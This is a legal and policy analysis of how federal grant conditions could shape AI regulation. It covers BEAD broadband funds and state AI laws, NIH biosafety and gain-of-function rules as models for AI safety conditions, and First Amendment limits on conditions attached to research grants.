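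In August, an appeals court reached a similar split result over thousands of frozen grants from two Biden-era laws. It blocked the freeze but would not make the agencies pay (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). The Fourth Circuit has been stricter, sending a challenge to frozen and terminated grants out of the district court altogether because only the grant agreements promised the plaintiffs continued payment. But a federal court in Illinois kept a case about grant terminations, according to Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026).

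All this favors a recipient that sues early. The states in the transport case challenged the condition before losing any grants over it, so they were asking a judge to remove a term rather than to order the government to pay them. Agencies also gain some leverage from this, even when a condition is unlawful, because a terminated recipient may wait years for money it needs immediately.

### What an agency would need before it could require AI safety practices

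Suppose Congress funds a computing center that gives universities time on its machines, and the agency wants to add a safety condition. The statute requires recipients to report their progress, keep accounts and protect the equipment, and it ends with the same catch-all as the housing law, about running the program in "an effective and efficient manner".

The agency could probably require recipients to guard their passwords and report misuse of the machines, since those duties resemble the ones on the list. A rule that recipients must test any model trained at the center for dangerous abilities is less certain to hold up in court. The agency could argue that a program that produces dangerous models is not effective, and a university could answer that Congress created the center to support research and never mentioned safety. A rule covering every model the university trains anywhere would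 almost certainly fail, for the same reason that the discrimination terms failed outside the funded programs.

A short addition to the statute would remove most of the doubt:

"The Director may require recipients to test AI models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect model weights and to report serious incidents. These requirements may cover any model that a recipient develops, with or without program funds. They apply only to awards made after the Director publishes them."

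Because the text names the three practices, the agency does not have to argue that a word like "efficient" covers them. It could still choose the tests, as the health secretary could choose vaccination. The text includes the words "with or without program funds" because judges will not assume that Congress meant a condition to cover a recipient's other work. Those words would also draw the most opposition from universities, and a court might still ask whether such a broad condition is related to the center's purpose. The last sentence avoids the problem with the housing grants, whose terms changed after recipients had won their awards.

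If the agency plans to rely on self-attestation, Congress should also decide what happens to a recipient that lies. The False Claims Act would already apply. But after *King County*, in the western states, an agency cannot make recipients agree in advance that a false safety statement is material. It would have to prove materiality in each case unless Congress established it by law.

An agency without such a statute could still favor applicants with good safety plans when it awards competitive grants. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit allowed a similar preference, letting the Justice Department give extra points in a competition for police grants to applicants that planned to focus on immigration enforcement. This method is weaker than a requirement, because a university without a good safety plan could still apply and might win. It does not work for formula grants, which are not awarded by competition.

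Agencies also need authority from Congress to set conditions meant to weaken AI rules. In July 2025 the administration announced it would restrict AI-related funding for states with "burdensome" AI regulations. Just Security's *The AI Action Plan and Federalism* argues that Congress never authorized such a condition, and that the Senate had overwhelmingly rejected a similar one weeks earlier.

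## Broadband money and state AI laws, 2025–2026

The condition the Senate rejected in 2025 would have been attached to federal money for internet access. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for connecting homes and businesses that lack fast service. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, runs it.

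BEAD is a formula grant, but a state needs NTIA's approval before it can spend its share. *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles* (McGrail, 2026) explains that the formula bases each state's share on how many of its locations lack service. The state then submits a spending plan, and NTIA decides whether the plan is "in the public interest", serves the purposes of the law and fits one of six permitted uses. Five are building networks, connecting community institutions, mapping, wiring apartment buildings and helping people afford devices and get online. The sixth is any use that NTIA considers necessary "to facilitate the goals of the Program". If a state fails to use its share, NTIA must divide the money among the other states by the same formula.

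In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped BEAD's preference for fiber-optic cable, along with several labor, climate and price requirements, and made states hold new competitions open to wireless and satellite companies. Construction became much cheaper, and about $21 billion was left over. States had expected to spend such non-deployment funds on things like telehealth, job training, cybersecurity and digital literacy, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*. But NTIA withdrew its earlier approvals for these uses and did not say what would replace them.

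### The Senate's ten-year pause

That same month, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee tried to attach a ten-year pause on state AI regulation to BEAD. The House had already passed a direct ban on such regulation in a large budget bill. Senate rules let such a bill pass by a simple majority but limit it to measures that affect the budget, so the senators rewrote the ban as a funding condition.

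The bill would have added $500 million to BEAD, an increase of 1.2 percent. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed the pause and argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the condition would apply to much more than the new money. She read the bill as allowing NTIA to cancel BEAD money it had already committed to a state and attach the pause when it committed the money again. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair, said the pause would bind only states that took some of the $500 million.

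Cruz and Cantwell disagreed about how much money a state would risk by regulating AI. A state with $1 billion in existing BEAD money could expect about $12 million of the new money if NTIA divided it in the same proportions. If Cruz was right, the state could turn down the $12 million and keep both its AI laws and the $1 billion. Cantwell's view was that the state could lose the $1 billion if it kept regulating AI.

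A state that accepted the money might also have faced lawsuits from companies. Private parties can rarely enforce a funding condition, but the bill prohibited participating states from enforcing laws that restrict AI, and courts have read similar wording in an airline law as letting private parties sue to block state rules. Bullock and Arnold pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the bill did not make the loss of money the only penalty. An AI company could therefore have asked a judge to stop a state from enforcing its law, even if NTIA did not want to act.

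The Senate voted overwhelmingly to remove the pause. If the pause had become law, states could not have argued that an agency had invented the condition, but they could still have objected that Congress was changing the terms of money they had already accepted, which *Pennhurst* does not allow.

### From the Action Plan to the executive order

In its AI Action Plan, published later in July, the administration told agencies that give out discretionary money for AI to consider a state's AI rules and to limit funding where those rules might make the money less effective. It also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. The plan listed no state laws that would count against an applicant.

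President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. Within the same 90 days, NTIA had to issue a notice making states with those laws ineligible for non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

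Agencies also had to review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could add a similar condition. A state that already had a law on the list, or a law that the Justice Department was challenging, could qualify without repealing it by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

The order does not define "onerous", but it requires the evaluation to identify laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel AI companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution, including the First Amendment. As an example of the first kind, the order cites a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says may force models to give false results. The second kind could include the safety laws in California and New York, which require developers of the largest models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes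 and to report serious incidents.

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports a White House assurance that it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. But the order exempts child safety laws only from the legislation it asks the president's advisers to draft, not from the funding restriction. In *King County*, the government made a similar promise about its grant terms, but the Ninth Circuit judged the terms as written.

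### No list and no guidance

Both documents were due on March 11, 2026. Six weeks later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce had not completed or announced either the evaluation or the funding rule. No reliable report of either has appeared since, although some online accounts say that Commerce published its list on the due date.

States were also waiting for NTIA to tell them how they could use the $21 billion. NTIA held listening sessions in the spring. In June its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance would come "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

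On September 3 NTIA announced a new round of construction for locations that earlier rounds had missed. It left other uses to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026) and said the next day that this guidance would not come right away. On September 30 senators from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asking for the guidance (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). NTIA appears not to have issued it by early December.

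The new construction round reduces the amount of money the AI condition can apply to. A policy institute at New York Law School estimated that the round could use between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, leaving roughly $12 billion to $15 billion. The executive order restricts only non-deployment funds, so a state with an "onerous" AI law can apparently still compete for the construction money.

AI policy was only part of the reason for the delay. NTIA had stopped approving non-deployment uses six months before the executive order, and members of Congress disagreed about how to spend the leftover money. The delay affected every state, including those with no AI laws that anyone would call onerous.

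### Do state AI laws harm broadband networks?

The executive order told NTIA to explain how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws threatens BEAD. The agency has not published that explanation, but the likely argument is that a network is worth building if people use it, and AI applications give them a reason to want fast connections. If each state has its own AI rules, developers face higher costs and small companies may stay out of some states, so fewer people subscribe. A rural company that built its network with BEAD money has few customers to begin with, so it might struggle to maintain the lines.

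This resembles the winning argument in *South Dakota v. Dole* about teenagers crossing state lines to drink, but a presidential commission had studied that problem before Congress acted. The executive order directed NTIA to reach a particular conclusion and left the agency to find the reasons.

The condition would also do little to make state laws uniform. Commerce would identify the laws it found onerous, and the other states could keep 40 different sets of milder rules. A company that sells nationwide would still need to learn all of them.

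McGrail objects that the argument has no natural limit. Cryptocurrency also uses the internet, so under that argument NTIA could withhold broadband money from states that regulate cryptocurrency strictly. The same could be said of online gambling or streaming video.

The argument is weakest on the purpose of the leftover money. BEAD's permitted uses include helping people afford devices and get online, which increases the number of subscribers. If NTIA withheld that money because a state's AI law might reduce demand for broadband, NTIA would probably be reducing demand.

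### The legal tests

No court has ruled on the BEAD condition, because NTIA has not imposed it. In the most detailed analysis available, McGrail concludes that the states would probably win. He works for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and used to advise a deputy secretary of commerce, so his view is not neutral. But his argument rests mainly on the text of the BEAD statute, 47 U.S.C. § 1702.

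States may have trouble getting a judge to consider the question. Recipients won most of the recent grant cases under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the BEAD statute exempts NTIA's decisions from that act. Any challenge to a decision "under this section" must go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which has to uphold the decision unless it involved corruption, fraud or similar misconduct.

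A state could reply that a decision NTIA had no power to make is not a decision under the statute, but the Supreme Court recently described such claims as narrow. Constitutional claims have a better chance, because courts are reluctant to read a law as barring them entirely. A state might therefore want to frame its case as a constitutional claim about clear notice, even though the main question would still be what the BEAD statute allows.

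For statutory authority, the administration relies on NTIA's duty to check that a plan is in the public interest and serves the purposes of the law. "Public interest" is broad on its own, but the statute applies it to "the use of funds proposed," which suggests that NTIA should judge the spending plan rather than the state's other laws. NTIA can reject a plan that costs too much or serves homes that already have good internet, but a state's rules on AI hiring software have no bearing on the quality of its plan.

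The funding formula is another problem for the administration. If a state had $400 million left after construction and NTIA declared it ineligible because of its AI law, the statute would require NTIA to send that money to other states. Congress based each state's share on how many locations lacked internet service, and NTIA would in effect be changing the shares to reflect AI policy.

The sixth permitted use gives NTIA more discretion because it covers anything the agency finds necessary for the program's goals. But courts usually read a catch-all like this in light of the other items on the list, as the Ninth Circuit did with the housing statute, and the other five uses all concern getting people connected. The clause also lets NTIA approve additional ways to spend money, which is different from letting it add conditions on a state's laws.

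McGrail adds that the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of "vast economic and political significance". Courts have mostly applied this rule, the major questions doctrine, to regulations rather than grants. A judge might still apply it to an attempt to shape national AI policy through a broadband law that never mentions AI.

The administration has a practical advantage because NTIA does not have to approve every use a state proposes. The agency could reject a state's digital literacy program and say only that the program was a poor use of money. A state that suspected the real reason was its AI law would have to prove that in a court that can overturn the decision only for misconduct.

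**Clear notice.** NTIA could name the disqualifying laws before any state applied, so each state would know exactly what it had to give up. That may not be enough, because the Spending Clause requires the notice to come from the statute, or at least from rules the statute clearly authorizes. BEAD has no AI condition for a regulation to clarify, so NTIA's notice would probably fail in both the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits. A challenge would be heard in Washington, D.C., where neither court's rulings are binding, but a judge could find their reasoning persuasive.

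**Relatedness.** Courts have required very little relatedness when Congress wrote the condition. McGrail expects courts to resolve this question the same way as the dispute over authority, since a judge who believes that AI laws threaten BEAD's purposes would also find them related to BEAD. The breadth of the condition could still hurt the administration, because it would cover any onerous AI law, including one on medical chatbots or police software that has no measurable effect on internet subscriptions.

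Coercion is the states' weakest argument. West Virginia, one of the states with the most to lose, could forfeit about $570 million in non-deployment funds, or about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion annual budget. That share is closer to the loss in *Dole* than to the one in *NFIB*. West Virginia would also lose the money only once, whereas the Medicaid funding at stake in *NFIB* came every year.

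States could point out that they had been counting on the money, and that NTIA had approved some of their plans before it changed the rules. Those facts help their case, but they would probably not make a single loss of 3 percent amount to compulsion.

### What states did before any ruling

A funding condition can influence a legislature before a court considers it. In April 2026, Missouri legislators hesitated over an AI bill because they thought it might put about $900 million in broadband money at risk, the Missouri Independent reported. The Commerce Department had not yet named any state laws as onerous, so they could not check whether their bill would count as one.

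White House officials also put more direct pressure on state legislators, calling them to push for changes to AI bills, especially in Republican states, according to Axios. Legislators who got these calls might well have thought of the broadband money, even if nobody mentioned it.

Other states continued to pursue AI laws. By June, legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and some of the sponsors were Republicans. Illinois lawmakers voted almost unanimously to require independent audits of whether large AI developers follow their own safety policies. Asked about Trump's threat, the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent". By then, the White House had given no sign that it had withheld money from any state over an AI law.

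In the first half of 2026, 29 states passed AI laws, down from 39 in the first half of 2025, according to Tech Policy Press's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). The states that passed laws had an average of $742.2 million in BEAD funding, compared with $920.9 million for the others. States with more funding at stake may have been more cautious, though the averages alone don't establish this.

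Two large states account for most of that gap. Texas has the biggest BEAD allocation, about $3.3 billion, and its legislature holds no regular session in even-numbered years. California has the second biggest, about $1.9 billion, and its legislature was still in session on July 1 and likely to pass AI laws later in the year. Without those two, the average for states that had passed no AI law drops to about $745 million, almost the same as for the states that had. The comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that broadband money held legislatures back, though it cannot rule out cases like Missouri's, where a single state weakened or delayed a bill.

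Colorado weakened its 2024 AI act, the law that Trump's order criticized, but probably not mainly because of broadband money. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the act, and in May 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy group EPIC's objection that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it once, so the lawsuits may have sped up a change that was coming anyway.

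### California's separate dispute

California has more AI laws than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), so it would be an obvious target for the BEAD condition. In November 2026 the state accepted about $1.4 billion in BEAD money while disputing the federal terms on grounds unrelated to AI.

Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, reports that California still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic, and its carrier-of-last-resort rules, which require certain phone companies to serve anyone in their area who asks. NTIA did not change its position.

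Companies that build networks with BEAD money must also offer a low-cost plan, and NTIA does not let states set its price, even when state law requires a particular rate. Community Networks' *Affordability Law Whodunnit Gets Less Mysterious, But Murkiness Remains* quotes the agency's reasoning. Congress prohibited NTIA from regulating rates, and NTIA has to approve each plan, so the agency believes it cannot approve a price that a state has dictated. A state could answer that Congress restricted NTIA's power, not state law.

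These conditions are easier to defend than the AI condition because they govern the internet service that BEAD pays for. They are also in force. California has accepted the money, so the terms probably bind it unless a court removes them. If the state enforces its rules against a company that BEAD funds, NTIA could try to take some of the money back.

### Using broadband money to strengthen safety rules

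If a later president wanted states to require safety tests for powerful AI models and told NTIA to withhold non-deployment funds from states that refused, the same legal objections would apply. The BEAD statute mentions neither AI safety nor AI innovation, and the formula would still give each state its share. NTIA could argue that people will subscribe to broadband only if they trust AI products, but that argument would be no stronger than the current one about fragmented laws. Congress would have to explicitly authorize a safety condition.

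Even with those words, strengthening a state law is harder than preventing one. A state without an AI law can satisfy the December order by doing nothing. A state that already has one can sign an agreement not to enforce it, which costs nothing, and federal officials would notice if the state broke the agreement by suing a developer. A state that promised to enforce a safety law would have to hire people who understand AI models, investigate developers and perhaps fight them in court. If it instead passed the law and neglected it, as Louisiana did with its drinking age, federal officials would have to look closely to find out.

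A vague threat is more useful for blocking laws than for improving them. A Missouri legislator who does not know what "onerous" means can avoid the risk by dropping the bill. If the condition instead required an "adequate" AI safety law, the legislature would need to know which developers the law had to cover, what they had to test and how quickly they had to report an incident in order to comply.

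BEAD money also arrives only once, while highway funds come every year, so a state that lowered its drinking age today would start losing money. If BEAD had required states to have an AI safety law, a state that had spent its last BEAD dollar could repeal the law and risk only a clawback, and federal agencies rarely recover grant money. AI models change every few months, so a safety condition would work better on a program that pays out every year.

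A safety condition would probably also meet the same political resistance as the current one. Withholding broadband money hurts rural residents who have no influence over AI developers. Republican senators from Nebraska, Kansas, Maine and Louisiana have pressed the administration to release BEAD money or to say how states can spend it, although none was defending a state AI law.

Supporters of stronger rules may have a more direct route through federal legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding new requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, 2026, with Democrats due to take control of the House in January, Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand and override weaker ones. Developers would have to meet the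 federal minimum in every state, including those that had never asked for federal money.

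## Research grants: safety rules and free speech

Universities and nonprofit laboratories depend on federal grants, so the government could require AI safety practices as a condition of funding. It already does this in biology, where researchers who do genetic engineering at federally funded institutions have followed safety rules for nearly 50 years because their grants require it.

### The NIH Guidelines

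The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, wrote the rules for research on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. Any institution that takes NIH money for this research must set up an Institutional Biosafety Committee and register it with the agency.

Under the current NIH Guidelines, a researcher who plans one of the riskier experiments first assesses the danger, starting with the organism's risk group. The four groups range from organisms that do not make healthy adults ill (group 1) to those likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually cannot treat (group 4). The researcher then considers how the experiment might change the organism, and the committee approves both the assessment and the safety precautions. If a researcher wants to add a gene that might help a group 2 bacterium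 spread, the committee can require the precautions used for group 3.

If an institution receives NIH funding for recombinant research, the Guidelines apply to all such research there, "irrespective of the source of funding". For example, if a university has an NIH grant to alter the genes of mice, a professor there who alters viruses with a drug company's money must also follow the Guidelines. A university whose only NIH grants are for psychology does not have to follow them.

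Applying the rules to privately funded research as well makes sense for safety, because a modified virus is equally dangerous whoever paid for it. It also prevents the professor from avoiding the committee by moving a risky experiment to a private budget.

If the virus project breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end its funding for all recombinant research at the university. It can also require advance approval for every such project. The mouse researchers could lose their grant because of a colleague's mistake, which gives the whole university a reason to watch the virus laboratory. The psychology department's grants are not at risk under the Guidelines. Limiting the penalty to one field of research makes it easier to defend the condition as related to the funding.

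A local committee does most of the checking, and its members may work alongside the people they review. Institutions must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures to dangerous organisms immediately. Anyone who learns of a violation may also report it to NIH.

The wording leaves much to the institution's judgment. According to training slides posted by Nova Southeastern University, this flexibility suits different institutions but can leave them unsure what NIH expects. The slides also quote a passage in which NIH admits that the Guidelines "will never be complete or final" and makes institutions responsible for following the Guidelines' intent. A university can accept that if it and NIH usually agree. If NIH ended a grant over a violation of the intent alone, the university could argue, as Pennsylvania did in *Pennhurst*, that it had no clear notice.

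An AI rule that covered work paid for by others would need explicit authority from Congress, as *King County* showed. Even then, it would not reach laboratories that take no federal money. NIH invites these laboratories to follow the Guidelines and has procedures to protect their commercial secrets, but a private company that declines loses nothing. Most of the leading AI developers' work also receives no federal money.

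NIH is now replacing the Guidelines. According to a comparison NIH (2026) published in August, the draft replacement would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms, but not genetically modified plants. Instead of sending NIH an annual list of committee members, each institution would sign a promise to comply, which NIH would have to approve every four years. Institutions would also have to post every incident report on a public website, including those for accidents too minor to report to NIH. In return, a single committee member could approve some low-risk experiments.

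These changes would reduce routine work and give outsiders more to check. The public comment period closed on October 19, 2026. NIH planned to publish the final policy in the fall, and the existing Guidelines apply until it does.

### The 2025 order on dangerous biological research

The Guidelines mostly govern how researchers do an experiment, while a newer set of rules determines whether the government will fund some experiments at all. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "gain-of-function" research, which might make a germ more dangerous. He also told officials to write a permanent policy, which the United States Government (2026) approved on July 20 and released on July 28.

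The policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers only experiments that could cause serious harm to society and that seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven results. These include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct germ.

An experiment that only might produce such a result can still receive money after a review. The process works as follows:

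1. Before applying, the researcher decides whether the project could be dangerous gain-of-function research and signs a statement with the answer. An official at the institution certifies the application "under penalty of law".
2. If the answer is yes or maybe, the researcher and a review group at the institution analyze the risks and benefits. The group must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
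3. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and the group write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
4. A single independent body, which serves all federal agencies, recommends whether to fund the project. The funding agency then adds the safety plan to the terms of the award.
5. The institution's review group checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

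Each year, the independent body may audit up to 25 percent of the self-attestations in which researchers answered no. Similar audits would be useful in any AI condition, because researchers who are wrong about the danger of their work will mostly be among those who said it was safe.

A researcher whose project turns out to be dangerous must stop it and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognize and report the danger can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. The institution can face the same penalties.

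The new policy's main weakness is how it defines the research it covers. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier policies applied to a limited list of pathogens, while the new one depends on what the research might cause. A list is easy to follow, but a scientist can create something dangerous that is not on it. A definition based on consequences covers new threats, but each researcher has to predict them. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter rules worry that the vague wording will confuse people. AI evaluators have the same choice between a fixed list of tests and a general duty to look for danger.

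The policy also restricts privately funded research less than the NIH Guidelines do. An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must identify dangerous research that others fund and report it to its main funding agency each year, but the ban on funding does not stop that research. An institution with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, although refusing "may affect" whether it can get federal money later. That warning might matter to a small biotechnology company that hopes to win a grant. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law.

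The rules are only partly in force. Agencies have until mid-January 2027, 180 days from July 20, to publish their own instructions. The 2025 suspension continues until they do and the review bodies are ready. Cobb reports that projects NIH flagged in June 2025 also remain suspended.

The 2025 order also directed agencies to require recipients to agree that compliance is "material" to payment. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar term in *King County*, so a university in the western states could challenge this requirement.

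The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit research done entirely on computers, including AI research, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. This holds even if researchers develop software or use it to design new biological agents. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to create the designed organism in a laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor computational research. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with the administration's AI Action Plan, which warned that AI could help people make harmful pathogens.

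The exemption protects a lot of useful research, such as vaccine design. It also lets a university use a federal grant to train a model that is good at designing dangerous viruses, and release it, without breaking the policy. Someone who downloaded the model might then make a virus it designed in a laboratory that had never taken federal money.

### What AI grants already require

The White House probably left grants out of its AI rules deliberately. Under President Biden, it put risk controls on biology grants, and advocacy groups had asked it to do the same for AI. Individual agencies did little to fill the gap. Bateyko and Levy studied grant notices and found only nine programs with AI conditions.

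They searched notices from Grants.gov, the government's main grant website, for 13 terms drawn from White House definitions of AI, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model". This produced 633 notices, and reading them removed the ones that mentioned AI only in passing. In the remaining 407, the agencies' purposes were as follows:

| What the agency wanted | Notices |
|---|---|
| Research on AI or its uses | 124 |
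| Other work for which it suggested AI as a tool | 109 |
| Education or job training in AI | 108 |
| A working AI tool | 60 |
| Partnerships with business | 6 |

The nine programs with conditions mostly asked applicants to disclose something about AI or told them not to use it. In 2024 the Department of Energy asked applicants which AI methods they would use and who would be responsible for them. The Library of Congress banned recipients from using tools such as ChatGPT to write educational materials, but allowed them for spell-checking. In a water pollution program, the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box" methods, including machine learning.

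The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department, set the condition closest to a safety test. In 2018 it funded AI tools to combat human trafficking and required recipients to hand over their prototypes at the end of their projects so that outsiders could audit them. None of the conditions that Bateyko and Levy describe required a recipient to test a model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights.

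The paper also identifies 25 notices for work that could affect people's rights, such as predicting which people on probation will commit another crime. If an agency bought a system for that purpose, federal policy would require it to test the system before use and monitor it afterward. An agency that gives a local government money to do the same thing has no such duty.

The study probably misses some conditions on academic AI research. Its sample excludes the National Science Foundation and NIH, both major research funders, because they publish their full notices elsewhere. The sample also ends in 2024, so it omits a January 2025 notice with a request that people studying AI in criminal justice identify risks to safety and rights.

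Research grants may lack AI safety conditions partly because agencies lack expertise. The State Department declined to fund AI projects in one program partly because it had nobody who could evaluate them. An agency without such staff could copy a safety condition from another department, but it could not judge the quality of a university's test results.

### When a condition controls speech

Biosafety rules mostly cover equipment and organisms. Conditions on AI grants are more likely to affect what researchers publish, which raises First Amendment questions. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not require someone to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit. But every grant favors some speech over other speech, and an agency that pays for a campaign against smoking does not have to fund one in favor of it.

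The Supreme Court has tried to separate the two situations by looking at where the condition applies. *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) concerned regulations that barred clinics with federal family planning grants from using the funded projects to counsel patients about abortion, refer them for one or promote it. The Court upheld the rules 5 to 4. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the government may pay for one activity without paying for another. A clinic could still offer abortion counseling if it kept that work separate from the federal project. The dissenters objected that the rules controlled what doctors told patients who had come to them for advice.

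Rehnquist also cautioned that universities are a traditional place for free expression, where the First Amendment's rules against vague and overly broad restrictions limit what the government can do through funding. The remark did not affect the result, but it gives universities an argument that the clinics lacked.

In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Court upheld the law that requires libraries to filter internet access if they take federal money for it. Four justices reasoned that Congress could decide what kind of library service to buy, and that a library could offer unfiltered access at its own expense. Two others agreed with the result, partly because librarians could turn off the filter for an adult who asked.

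Justice Stevens noted in dissent that a library using the subsidy for one computer had to filter all of them, so the case shows that a condition can sometimes extend beyond the equipment the government pays for. It is less clear that a condition can also cover research the government doesn't fund at a private university, because the four justices never decided whether public libraries have First Amendment rights of their own.

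The clearest limit comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had funded private groups to fight HIV abroad. It barred them from using the money to promote the legalization of prostitution and required them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this pledge would drive away the sex workers they were trying to help. They challenged the pledge but not the spending restriction.

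The Court struck down the pledge by 6 to 2. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may define what a program pays for, but may not use the money to control speech outside the program. A group cannot oppose prostitution while it spends federal money and then be neutral the rest of the time, so the pledge also controlled what the group said outside the program. Roberts admitted that the line is hard to draw, because Congress can describe almost any condition as part of the program. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that the government may choose partners who share its aims.

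The rule works differently for public universities because they are part of state government. The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress may not make a government recipient violate an individual's freedom of speech. A state university could therefore object to a condition that required it to silence its professors, while a private university would object that the condition restricted its own speech.

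### Harvard's grants

The largest current dispute over university funding and speech began in April 2025, when the Trump administration demanded changes to Harvard's governance and policies. These demands were not conditions in a grant. Harvard refused. The government then froze its research funding and in May sent letters ending many of its grants. The administration defended the cuts as a response to antisemitism on campus.

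In September 2025, Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Harvard for rejecting its demands. She found that the affected research had little connection to discrimination against Jews (Casey and Thanawala, 2026, *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts*). She ordered the government to restore more than $2.6 billion in funding.

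Under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which southern school districts faced in the 1960s, an agency responding to discrimination must first seek voluntary compliance, then offer a hearing and make formal findings before it cuts off money. The government skipped these steps when it cut Harvard's funding, and this was a major concern when the First Circuit heard the government's appeal on October 5, 2026. The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026) quotes Judge Sandra Lynch's objection: "there are no findings. There was no investigation."

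The government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, barely mentioned antisemitism. He accepted that Harvard could object under the First Amendment to interference with its courses, but argued that it had no right to money. He said the dispute over the terminated grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. He also pointed to language in the grants that lets the government stop payment "for any policy reason", even Harvard's use of lead paint. Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, answered that the university was seeking protection from future retaliation rather than a refund.

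All three judges seemed skeptical of the government's position, but they appear not to have ruled by early December, so Burroughs's decision is the latest ruling on the funding. In August 2026 a different judge dismissed a separate Justice Department lawsuit accusing Harvard of ignoring antisemitism. The government has appealed that decision too.

The case matters for AI safety because an agency can use a valid grant condition to punish speech. Suppose a grant lets an agency stop payment for any policy reason, and a professor publishes an article attacking the government's AI policy. If the agency cancels the professor's grant the next week and cites a late safety report, a court could still find retaliation. The agency would have a better defense if it had investigated the report, given the university a chance to correct it, and treated other late reports the same way.

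Universities cannot rely on the courts to remove the pressure quickly. Harvard's case was still on appeal more than a year after Harvard won. A university with less money might accept the demands to keep its laboratories open.

### Three conditions on an AI model

Suppose a university trains one protein-design model with a federal grant and another with money from a drug company. The agency that awarded the grant is considering whether to require the university to test its models for dangerous abilities, publish the results, and keep the weights private. Suppose also that Congress has authorized AI safety conditions, so the remaining question is whether these would violate the university's right to free speech.

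A testing requirement is the easiest condition to defend because it mostly regulates conduct. The university must find out whether a model could help someone design a toxin, but it can express any opinion about the result. When the model is federally funded, the test is part of the work the government is paying for, like safety precautions in a genetics laboratory.

Requiring the same test for the company's model would resemble the NIH Guidelines. The university could argue that training a model is inquiry protected by the First Amendment, and courts have not settled how much protection it receives. But the test would not stop the university from training the model or stating its findings. A condition requiring tests for "harmful ideas" would be easier to challenge, because it could discourage research on unpopular subjects and would raise the vagueness objection that Rehnquist mentioned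 in *Rust*. Naming the abilities to test, such as designing specific kinds of toxins, would avoid both problems.

The agency could require a public report on the federally funded model as part of the project. NIH already requires researchers to make papers from its grants freely available. The condition should require facts, such as which tests the university ran and how the model scored, and leave the university free to explain why it thinks a test is misleading.

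A university would have a much stronger objection to a rule requiring it to publish results for the company's model, since the government would be compelling speech about work it had not funded. The 2013 ruling concerned a statement of belief, and a court might be more lenient toward a requirement to report facts. The safest approach would be to require a confidential report to the agency. The July 2026 biology policy already requires institutions to report privately funded research in this way, and includes a promise to protect commercial secrets.

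Any condition that required the university to endorse a view would probably fail for both models. For example, an agency could not make it adopt a policy stating that AI development should slow down, or issue a statement that AI poses no serious danger.

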